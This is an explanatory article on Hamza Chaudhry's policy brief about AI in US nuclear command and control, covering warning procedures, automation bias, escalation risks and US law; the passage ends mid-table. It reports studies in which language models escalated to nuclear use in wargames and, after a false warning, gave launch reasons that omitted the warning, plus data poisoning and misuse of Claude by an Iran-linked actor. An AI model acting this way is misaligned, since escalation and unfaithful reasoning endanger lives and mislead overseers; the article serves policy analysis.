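# Hamza Chaudhry on AI in nuclear command, control and communications

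## Chaudhry's work and the nuclear command system it concerns

Hamza Chaudhry is the AI and National Security Lead at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Chaudhry works in Washington on grantmaking and engagement with the federal government, according to FLI's page *Hamza Chaudhry*. This work covers the overlap of AI with weapons of mass destruction and cyber capabilities, the use of AI in military systems (including nuclear command and control), and the security of the computing power that AI runs on. Chaudhry studied international relations at the London School of Economics and public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School.

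Chaudhry's central published claim about nuclear weapons is that the person who gives the final order may still not control the decision. Officials who want to reassure the public usually promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it is taken. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a policy brief for FLI, Chaudhry and Landon Klein (2023) argue that approval at the very end of the process is unlikely to prevent escalation if machines have already shaped what the person believes. They call instead for "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but in its demanding sense it requires that the person have the understanding, time and authority to reject the machine's output, not just a formal right to approve.

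Whether the claim is right depends a good deal on what happens before anyone asks a president for a decision.

### From the first alarm to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links that detect an attack, support a decision on nuclear use and transmit orders. In the United States it governs more than 3,700 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The Federation (FAS) is a think tank founded in 1945 by builders of the first atomic bombs. The system must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, two demands that conflict. The FAS report gives the number of programmes in the network as over 200, and elsewhere as over 250 when counting separate sensors and pieces of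 equipment.

In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026), a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, follows the nuclear command system through an imagined Russian first strike. The account starts with the satellites, radars and data processing that give early warning of a possible missile attack. The first sign would probably come from satellites that sense the heat of a rising missile. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain watch the shortest routes over the pole.

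US practice requires a second, independent source before anyone treats a warning as reliable, a rule called "dual phenomenology". Satellites and radars suit this rule because satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a single fault or unusual weather should not fool both. The rule is not absolute, and Hays allows that a satellite warning alone might be enough to wake the president. The United States has also closed south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to missiles from the south and presumably makes it harder to confirm a warning of them with a second source.

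An attack from another continent may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and missiles from submarines, regional launchers or hypersonic systems may leave only a few minutes.

Within that time officers hold a series of scripted conference calls. The first assesses the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a "missile attack conference" confirms the details and coordinates the response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The calls connect the president and the defence secretary with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Many alarms should go no further than the first call. In 1979, when someone's error with a training tape caused a false warning at the North American air defence command, the process stopped at a threat assessment conference.

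The president alone can authorise a strike. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and secure communications, and the president proves their identity with codes from a card. The options come from a library of prepared plans, which Strategic Command can adapt to the crisis. The US government deliberately does not disclose whether it would launch on an unambiguous warning, wait for the first detonations, or absorb the whole attack before answering. This matters for the question of AI because a president who launches on warning, rather than waiting for detonations, can start a war because of a bad sensor reading.

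Once the president decides, the Pentagon's command centre sends short encrypted messages simultaneously by satellite, by radio, and from aircraft that trail long antennas and broadcast at frequencies low enough to reach submerged submarines. Two people at the receiving end must independently confirm the message. Electronic locks on most of the weapons open only to authenticated codes, and Hays notes that the locks were designed to slow the process down. Commanders can recall bombers but cannot disable a land-based missile after launch.

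People perform checks throughout the chain, but for different things. The two-person rule and the codes confirm that an order comes from the president, but not that the attack that prompted it is real. That is assessed earlier, at the sensor and conference stages, where software already does some of the work.

### Where AI already is, and where it might go

This system has used automation from the start. In the 1950s large computers processed radar data for American air defence, and by the 1970s warning satellites used software to distinguish missile plumes from the background. Whether this counted as AI would not have been a useful question then, but it matters now because the term covers very different things. Older, rule-based AI follows instructions that people wrote. Machine learning finds patterns in data and can behave in ways its designers did not foresee. Generative AI, the kind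 behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces new text, images or sound.

The clearest public attempt to place these on the nuclear chain is a one-day unclassified workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held with FLI, its funder, on 27 February 2025. Thirty people attended, from the executive and legislative branches, universities, think tanks, funders and the national security community. According to the FAS report, published that June, the United States already uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, for instance to combine data from several command centres for early warning. It is probably exploring machine learning too, but it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI. The participants then went through the network by function.

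| Function | Use of AI, present or possible | How participants saw the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and managing forces | Predicting when parts will fail; logistics | Little risk, and perhaps a gain in safety |
| Early warning | Rule-based software that merges streams of sensor data | Low |
| Communications | Verifying identities and signals; operating when links are cut | Rises if the AI is generative |
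| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | Combining satellite, sensor and human reports | Rises if the AI is generative |
| War planning | Preparing the menu of options | Higher; needs much data based on fact, not theory |
| Targeting | Identifying targets; setting the speed and height of delivery | Higher, though participants discussed it less |
| Decision support | Predicting an adversary's behaviour; analysing how it sees US forces | Higher, and the main subject of the day |

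Decision support, the last entry in the table, means software that interprets a situation or suggests options to a human who still formally makes the decision. The table stops short of launch authority, which the report recommends putting off limits to AI altogether.

The low rating for early warning deserves the most caution. It seems right for the older software, whose rules people wrote and can inspect. But the workshop also proposed a general test, that AI output is less worrying when nobody is in a hurry and a human can check it, and early warning leaves little time. The technology is also changing. Hays reports that AI is being explored as a way to tell real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight, and that the Missile Defense Agency has tried AI-driven algorithms for sorting missile tracks in cluttered conditions. Judging whether a launch is real is a different job from merging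 data streams. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a later and broader report from the same partnership with FLI, places failures in early warning among the rare events with disproportionate consequences.

A serious argument for using AI near the decision itself is that it could give decision-makers more time. Hays reasons that if software made the warning data clearer, the conferences could run longer and include more people. Some participants at the workshop agreed that more time would help, but others worried that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and leave less time in practice. According to the FAS report, nobody has compared AI with other ways of gaining time, such as a change of doctrine, which might carry less risk.

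The workshop was unclassified, so its picture of a largely secret network is partial, and the report does not tally who agreed with what. The ratings are informed opinion, but they are still useful, mainly because they break up the question of whether AI should be in nuclear command, which nobody can sensibly answer as a whole.

Much of the American network is too old to run modern AI, and its modernisation is at a fairly early stage. The workshop's participants saw this as a chance to decide where AI should and should not be used before engineers finalise the designs.

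The report says that there is no known US guidance or set of metrics for judging a proposed use of AI in NC3, or for comparing it with alternatives. Some may exist in secret, since the Pentagon classifies its rules for certifying such systems. Congress had already passed a statement of policy in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and names three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision. At least the last two concern what happens after the president has decided, and the clause does not mention what the president is told beforehand.

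General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, went further in a statement to the Senate in March 2025, a month after the workshop. Cotton wrote that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise to the earlier stages that worry Chaudhry and Klein, though the aim to "accelerate" decisions works against it. Neither the statute's clause nor Cotton's passage provides a test for whether a particular system may go into a particular part of the network, which the workshop had found to be missing.

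The newer reports do not suggest that the gap has closed. Hays found in January 2026 that the military is deploying new satellite networks faster than anyone can work out how to certify them for nuclear use, and asked how officials could assure safety when AI helps combine the data. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists recommended approval tiered by risk, independent review and audit logs for AI in "nuclear-adjacent" systems.

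### The written record

Chaudhry has published a small body of signed writing on this subject. According to FLI's biography, Chaudhry's work has featured in CNN, Fox, the Wall Street Journal, TIME, POLITICO, Axios, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, The Lancet and Foreign Affairs. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Hamza Chaudhry* also lists The Hill. "Featured" can mean a quotation or an article, so the list shows the work's reach but not what Chaudhry argued in each outlet.

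The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (28 October 2024) quotes Chaudhry, then a US policy specialist, on the AI memorandum the White House had just issued. Chaudhry called the memorandum a critical step and praised the authority it gave to the government's AI Safety Institute, but said a purely competitive approach to AI would be a mistake. Chaudhry wanted Washington to work with strategic competitors as well as allies, and to replace voluntary commitments with compulsory requirements. The statement does not mention nuclear command, though its call for cooperation with rivals is relevant to the subject.

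The main text is still the brief of 14 November 2023, which summarises the most pressing nuclear risks from AI and recommends policies to the federal government. Companion briefs cover biological weapons and cybersecurity. Chaudhry and Klein name four sources of nuclear risk: AI inside NC3, AI that helps a state find its enemy's weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks on arsenals and command systems, and AI-generated disinformation that is mistaken for a sign of attack.

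The brief refers to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which is the collection and analysis of information about an adversary's forces. Deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Better ISR threatens this capability because weapons such as mobile missile launchers protect their owner only while they are hard to find. The brief also uses "artificial escalation", FLI's term for a spiral in which rival states' AI systems react to each other faster than humans can judge or calm the situation.

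The brief reports no original research. Most of its seven notes cite journalism, policy magazines and FLI's own material, so its claims are only as reliable as those sources. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, wrote one of the papers that participants received before the 2025 workshop, and its central passage repeats the brief's argument about the human in the loop almost word for word. Like Chaudhry and Klein, he doubts that the humans in charge would challenge an AI system that reported an enemy launch. All three attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which the brief calls "machine bias". Chaudhry and Klein wrote in 2023 that "studies suggest it is unlikely" that people would object, while Aguirre wrote more cautiously that it "may prove unlikely".

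## How AI could lead to a mistaken or hurried nuclear decision

Chaudhry and Klein describe three ways in which AI inside NC3 could help cause an unintended nuclear war, even if no machine has the authority to launch. The AI could be wrong and people could believe it. It could reach a conclusion that nobody has time to check. Or rival states' AI systems could react to each other and pull both states towards war.

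### Wrong warnings that people accept

In the simplest case, software that has learned from past examples takes in sensor data and intelligence and produces a judgement, for instance that an enemy has launched a missile. An officer or a president then acts on it. Chaudhry and Klein expect this to fail at two points. The software is more likely to err here than in other fields because it has almost nothing relevant to learn from. Only two nuclear weapons have ever struck an enemy, both in 1945, when the nuclear landscape was very different. The people who receive the judgement are also unlikely to contradict it, "regardless of its validity".

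The argument about data is stronger for some tasks than for others. Militaries have watched many missile tests and space launches, so software that recognises a rising missile has enough examples to learn from. Software that predicts an adversary's intentions would need a record of how leaders behave in the hours before a nuclear attack, and no such record exists. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also points to the difference between peacetime data and crisis data. A system could perform well for years and then fail in the first real crisis.

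Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that on any given occasion the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions without one. A million such occasions would include 100 attacks, of which the system would catch 99. The other 999,900 occasions would produce about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack in 99 cases out of about 1,099, or 9% of the time:

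P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

If a person checks every alarm against a second source that is as accurate as the first and fails for unrelated reasons, nearly every alarm that passes the check is real. The benefit disappears quickly if the person sometimes accepts an alarm without checking it.

| How often the person accepts the alarm unchecked | Chance that a confirmed alarm is a real attack |
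|---|---|
| Never | 99% |
| One time in ten | 49% |
| Half the time | 16% |
| Always | 9% |

A small amount of deference therefore causes most of the harm. The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack is assumed to be before the alarm. In a severe crisis, where that chance might be 1 in 100, the same single alarm would mean a real attack 91% of the time. Believing the machine is then usually correct, which is part of why the habit is hard to resist.

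The best-known real case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and imperfect. Ground radar also showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

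Petrov had a second source and was willing to use it, which is what the person in the table needs. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so it is not certain that he alone prevented a war. The case only partly supports Chaudhry and Klein, because Petrov did what they think people are unlikely to do. They offer little evidence of how typical he was. On machine bias, they cite a 2021 BBC News article.

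Experiments provide somewhat better evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Automation bias seems to be real, but it varies with how much people know about AI, and those who know a little may be worse at using its advice than those who know nothing.

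A small student experiment came much closer to Petrov's situation. Its 113 participants faced five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, with less than two minutes for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI assessment gave a 67% chance of an attack and recommended a strike. Of the participants who had seen only reliable AI advice until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without AI advice and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake in an earlier round.

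The groups were small, so the main difference between them was about eight people, and most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same bad advice from a human, so the experiment cannot show whether participants deferred to the machine because it was a machine or would have deferred to any confident adviser. The results do suggest that automation bias depends on recent experience, so a long record of reliable service is itself a risk.

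Some people struck first on weak evidence with no AI involved (the 8.8%), so the fair comparison for a machine is a fallible human. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that advances in AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. The false alarm of 1979 began with a person's mistake over a training tape, and software that compared the warning with other data might have exposed the mistake sooner. Such software would reduce the danger only if its errors were independent of the ones it was meant to catch.

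### Conclusions that nobody has time to check

An AI system can be right and still be unsafe to rely on if the person deciding cannot tell whether it is right. Chaudhry and Klein say it is nearly impossible to determine how an advanced system gets from its data to its conclusion, a problem called opacity. Missiles arrive within minutes, so there would probably not be time to verify the conclusion independently either.

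Opacity matters less where other evidence exists. An officer can see that the radar screen is empty without understanding the satellite's software. But if software infers that an adversary is preparing to attack, radar can't confirm or refute this, and the officer can only examine the software's reasoning. The objection is therefore most serious for decision support, which was also the use that worried participants at the FAS workshop.

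A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows how an AI error can be hard to notice. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that a report sent around the US military during the war with Iran had wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write up the result in the military's usual format, which apparently made the mistake look like routine intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped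 the operation.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the decision was not a nuclear one. But it describes several people accepting a wrong answer whose origin was hidden. The check worked because someone had time to go back to the raw material. A president with 15 minutes to decide probably would not have time to do that.

Asking an AI for its reasons may not help much. The student experiment gave the same crises to two language models that are now long out of date. GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs after the false AI warning and in none without AI advice. In five of those nine launches, its stated reasons left out the warning. GPT-4 launched in 40% of runs after the warning and also in none without AI advice, so a second AI is not automatically an independent check on the first.

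Whether AI would leave more or less time for checking is disputed. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Peter W. Singer, who writes on military technology, warns that AI in the weapons themselves is shortening the time leaders have to decide. Boost-glide missiles use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so defenders detect them later. Singer says this cuts the usual 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. That may be too pessimistic for the United States, whose satellites should still detect the heat of the launch. But confirmation from radar, the second source the system depends on, would come late. Singer adds that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and leaders had time to discard them.

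Hays argues that AI could regain time for deliberation, but this is true only if commanders use the minutes it saves to think. If they thought the enemy was acting sooner, they would feel pressure to do so too.

### Rival systems that react to each other

Artificial escalation begins when two states each use AI to interpret the other's moves. One side's system detects a change, such as missile launchers leaving their base, and recommends a higher alert. The other side's system detects the alert and recommends matching it. Chaudhry and Klein call this a positive feedback loop, in which each system reacts to the other's output and tension rises without anyone intending it. Tension keeps building only if each response is at least as large as the move that provoked it; if both sides respond with a little less, the crisis dies down however fast the machines are. Speed matters because it determines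 whether anyone can intervene before the crisis escalates far.

Leaders might also choose not to intervene. A commander who believes the enemy decides at machine speed will fear that stopping to think means losing. That suspicion is enough to make the commander defer to an AI without trusting it, even if the enemy hasn't handed over any decisions. If the enemy suspects the same, both sides defer to machines that neither would otherwise have trusted. Chaudhry and Klein expect this to leave less time for clear communication and to encourage a first strike.

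There is no public record of this happening between nuclear forces. The nearest thing to a test is a simulation at King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

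The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or passed a given level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of Payne's games, both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing. Newspapers reported the 95% figure, but the AI Frontiers article repeats it as the rate at which models "reached for the nuclear trigger". All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the escalation ladder.

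Deadlines seemed to change behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully isolate their effect. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

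These numbers do not predict what a president would do with AI advice. The models were players, not advisers, no human could overrule them, and the game rewarded winning. The game also gave one of the two states a risk-tolerant leader. The samples are small (Gemini's 7% is a single game), and newer models have since replaced all three. A model briefing a cautious official might respond quite differently.

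Two of the findings seem relevant to decision support. A model that was passive without a deadline became aggressive when given one, so tests in calm conditions may reveal little about its advice in a crisis. And an adviser that never proposes a concession narrows the options before any human sees them. Payne also cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined US–China crisis. That comparison is more relevant because it includes the people the models would advise.

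### Whether leaders would listen to the machine

In the AI Frontiers article, Singer thinks that research of this kind addresses a situation that will not arise. In Singer's view, political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would neither hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine nor follow its advice against their own view, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026) see both opportunities and risks in nuclear AI, but agree in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that it is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They add that some work continues, for instance on NC3 cybersecurity.

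This is fairly convincing about launch authority, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a reason a government might want to automate it. They asked British MPs and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helped. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Such a threat is ordinarily hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but automation removes the chance to reconsider. The Soviet "Dead Hand" is a partial precedent. It would have passed launch authority to a lower-level officer if it detected an attack and lost contact with the leadership. However, the survey measured how targets would react, and is not evidence that any government plans such a system.

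In Chaudhry and Klein's argument, AI can lead to a mistaken nuclear decision even if humans keep launch authority, as long as leaders believe the information they receive, which they may not know a machine produced. The officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship had what looked like an ordinary report. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that experts have a related worry that nuclear decisions about targeting and escalation are getting harder to separate from conventional ones. If so, AI used in conventional intelligence and planning can influence a nuclear decision even if no one has approved it for NC3. Singer accepts much of this. The AI Frontiers article lists miscalculation, machine speed and arms racing as ways AI already makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war.

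Slovic and Lin (2026) give reason to doubt Singer's confidence in leaders' own judgement. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that people can misjudge even accurate information because their feelings do not keep pace with the number of deaths, an effect they call psychic numbing. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered whether to continue an imagined ground war with Iran or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it, compared with 27.6% of a separate group when it would cause 2 million deaths. When participants later saw the two strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

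The experiment did not involve AI, and survey respondents do not face the consequences of their answers. But the experiment exposes a gap in the 2023 brief, which concentrates on information that is wrong or impossible to check. Software that prepared an accurate list of options could still influence the decision by which options it placed side by side. In another example from Slovic and Lin, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for something worse.

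### Routes outside the command system

AI could also contribute to a nuclear crisis without entering NC3. Chaudhry and Klein begin with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Russia and China both use mobile missile launchers. If AI makes these easier to track, or a government merely believes it does, that government may build more weapons or use the ones it has before they are destroyed. In a 2018 article for the World Economic Forum, the policy researcher Edward Geist had already warned that autonomous systems could make catastrophic war more likely without killing anyone. The 2026 war with Iran offers some evidence both for and against the idea that AI makes hidden weapons easy to find. According to the AI Frontiers article, US drones hunted hidden missiles and drones with the help of AI, but the contest went on for months. A disarming first strike would require finding nearly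 all of an enemy's weapons at once. That ability seems a long way off, but a frightened government might act before it had proof that its enemy could do this.

Cyberattacks could also lead to a mistaken decision. AI helps attackers find unknown flaws in software and deceive people in sensitive positions, and Chaudhry and Klein fear that attackers could use both abilities against nuclear arsenals and command systems. An AI system inside NC3 would add another target, because an attacker might corrupt the data it learns from (data poisoning). This would undermine the false-alarm calculation above, which assumes that errors occur at random, because an attacker could choose when they occur. Schuler reports that an Iran-linked actor used Anthropic's Claude models to track US naval forces and research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment, which suggests some interest in military targets.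 Defenders also use AI, and the work on NC3 cybersecurity that Scharre and Depp mention may offset part of the danger.

Finally, Chaudhry and Klein imagine a fake recording so convincing that leaders take it for a sign of an imminent nuclear attack and have no time to check whether it is genuine. Leaders do fall for such material; the AI Frontiers article notes that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. A recording alone is less likely to trigger a launch, since US practice calls for confirmation from two kinds of sensor. A fake could do more harm by changing what leaders expect. If it persuaded them that the chance of an attack was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000, they would think the alarm in the illustration was 91% likely to be real, when the true figure was still 9%.

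## What human control would require

In all of these cases a person could still refuse to launch. Chaudhry and Klein argue that this power may come too late to do much good. Their brief does not set out the argument step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

1. A leader's choice depends on information that software and staff have already filtered.
2. The software can be wrong, and often nobody can explain how it reached its result.
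3. With missiles minutes away, nobody has time to do the filtering again.
4. A person therefore needs control at each step, including the early ones.

Presidents relied on filtered information long before AI, so the argument rests mostly on the claims about error, opacity and time. Even if those claims are all correct, a government could respond without requiring human control at each step. It could keep AI out of some steps altogether, which the brief also recommends, or give its leaders more time. Giving up the option to launch on warning would probably gain more time than any rule about software, but the brief does not propose it.

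John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, raises a similar worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He welcomes the growing agreement that only humans should decide to launch, but thinks it draws attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI may give leaders false confidence in what they see. Chaudhry and Klein concentrate on AI inside NC3, while Shanahan is at least as concerned about the conventional sensors, networks and intelligence tools around it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many others feed into them or could. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped their understanding of a crisis.

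Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, and a similar label might have prompted someone to check the report on the Chinese ship sooner. Shanahan also fears that people will dismiss a correct machine and trust their instincts, the reverse of automation bias. The brief does not discuss this risk, but officers taught only to doubt machines could miss a real attack.

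### Testing the idea on one warning

The brief asks the government to establish criteria for meaningful human control but does not supply them. A hypothetical case may help identify them. A duty officer in the first warning conference receives an AI summary that puts the chance of an attack at 95%.

The officer would need to know what the figure means. Suppose the software assumed a 1 in 100 chance of attack before it looked at the sensors, because the week had been tense. To reach 95% from there, the sensor readings must be about 1,900 times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm. If the right starting figure was 1 in 10,000, the same readings support a much lower estimate:

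odds of attack = (1 / 9,999) × 1,881 ≈ 0.19, or a probability of about 16%

An officer who sees only "95%" cannot tell these situations apart. The officer would also need to know which sensors the software used and whether a generative model wrote any of the summary. It would help to know how often the software had been right when it gave such a figure, but there is no record of this for nuclear attacks.

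The officer must be able to check the warning against evidence the software has not already used. If the software's summary included the radar data, an officer who looked at the radar screen would be counting the same evidence twice. The check must also fit into the time available, because a ten-minute procedure gives no control to an officer who has only five minutes.

Finally, the officer must be free to report the warning as unconfirmed and stop it from moving to the next conference, without risking their career for disagreeing with the machine. This freedom does little good if the 95% figure reaches the president by another route. One useful barrier, proposed by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), would be to separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry the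 result from one to the other.

Inspectors could test much of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends trying AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Inspectors could include false alarms in an exercise and count how many the operators accept without checking. In the earlier illustration, 99% of confirmed alarms were real if the person checked every alarm. Accepting one alarm in a hundred unchecked would lower that to 90%, so the pass mark would have to be strict. The exercise should also include simulated real attacks, because of the danger Shanahan describes. People may still behave differently in an exercise than when they believe the missiles are real.

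Software that detects a missile launch could perhaps pass such a test, but software that infers an adversary's intentions probably could not. If it fails, the brief's reasoning implies that its output should be kept out of the conference.

### The six recommendations

Chaudhry and Klein's main recommendation is to prohibit or very tightly constrain AI in the highest-risk areas of military decision-making. Within NC3, they want human control at each step, people who understand the criteria the software applies, and as little advanced AI as possible where safer alternatives exist. These measures are meant to guard against false warnings and conclusions that nobody can check. They also expect visible limits to reassure rivals. They do not specify which areas carry the highest risk, though the 2025 workshop's ranking partly does.

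The brief calls for a law extending meaningful human control to every potentially lethal use of conventional force. The concern is artificial escalation, since a nuclear crisis can grow out of a conventional clash between fast-moving systems. This is a very broad demand. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would be too slow, and a law that required time for a person to reject each shot might rule them out. The brief makes no exception for such weapons.

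A promise never to strike first and better hotlines address escalation and disinformation. If the United States had renounced first strikes, a fake recording of an American leader ordering one would look more suspicious, and a hotline would let the other side ask whether it was real. The promise is also the brief's only recommendation that bears directly on AI-assisted searches for hidden weapons, because it might calm a government that fears losing its arsenal. But a government that doubts the promise would still see its missile launchers becoming easier to find. Shanahan considers this kind of tracking especially destabilising.

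International standards are meant to restrain rival AI systems whose reactions could amplify each other. Chaudhry and Klein want Washington to set an example, possibly by advising against using AI at critical decision points. They also want it to strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the norms behind the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The American record is mixed. According to Shanahan, a draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

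Audits, stress tests and simulated attacks before the Pentagon buys an AI system would guard against errors and data poisoning. Congress has moved some way towards requiring them. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a legal analysis of the annual defence authorisation act, describes two duties from fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon must develop AI security standards that cover data poisoning and tampering, and it must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so the assessment could easily miss software used to brief a president.

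The Pentagon's leadership wants to move faster. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon has also asked to cut its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The remaining recommendation is research on managing AI risk in NC3, including ways to reduce automation bias, keep decisions at human speed and verify that intelligence is authentic. This research supports all the other recommendations because nobody can write a test for meaningful human control without knowing when people reject bad advice. The brief adds that the government should license and audit powerful civilian AI, since military rules would not stop disinformation or cyberattacks from elsewhere.

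### What US law and policy require

Chaudhry and Klein want a statute partly because they consider the Pentagon's rule, *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), too weak. The directive governs autonomy in weapon systems and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They object that this wording could permit very little judgment in some operations, and that new leaders could change the directive.

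The wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, reads it as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. On that reading, a person could assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 original. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the directive's review process for an urgent military need. Flexible wording has some merit because a defensive gun and a bomber need different supervision, but it gives inspectors no minimum standard to enforce.

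The directive's scope may matter more than its wording for nuclear decisions. It covers weapon systems, and software that summarises intelligence for a president probably isn't one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system, and notes that this would require a new definition.

The worry about new leaders has proved justified. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published revision. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as AI that people can monitor and correct. This standard is weaker than the brief's, because people can monitor a system without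 understanding its reasoning, and no correction can recall a land-based missile after launch.

The memorandum also rescinded the 2024 AI memorandum that Chaudhry had called a critical step, and its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably included an October 2024 framework that, according to the Arms Control Association, repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions.

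| Text | Legal force | What it does about AI and nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Policy of the Biden administration | Promises a human in the loop for informing and executing decisions |
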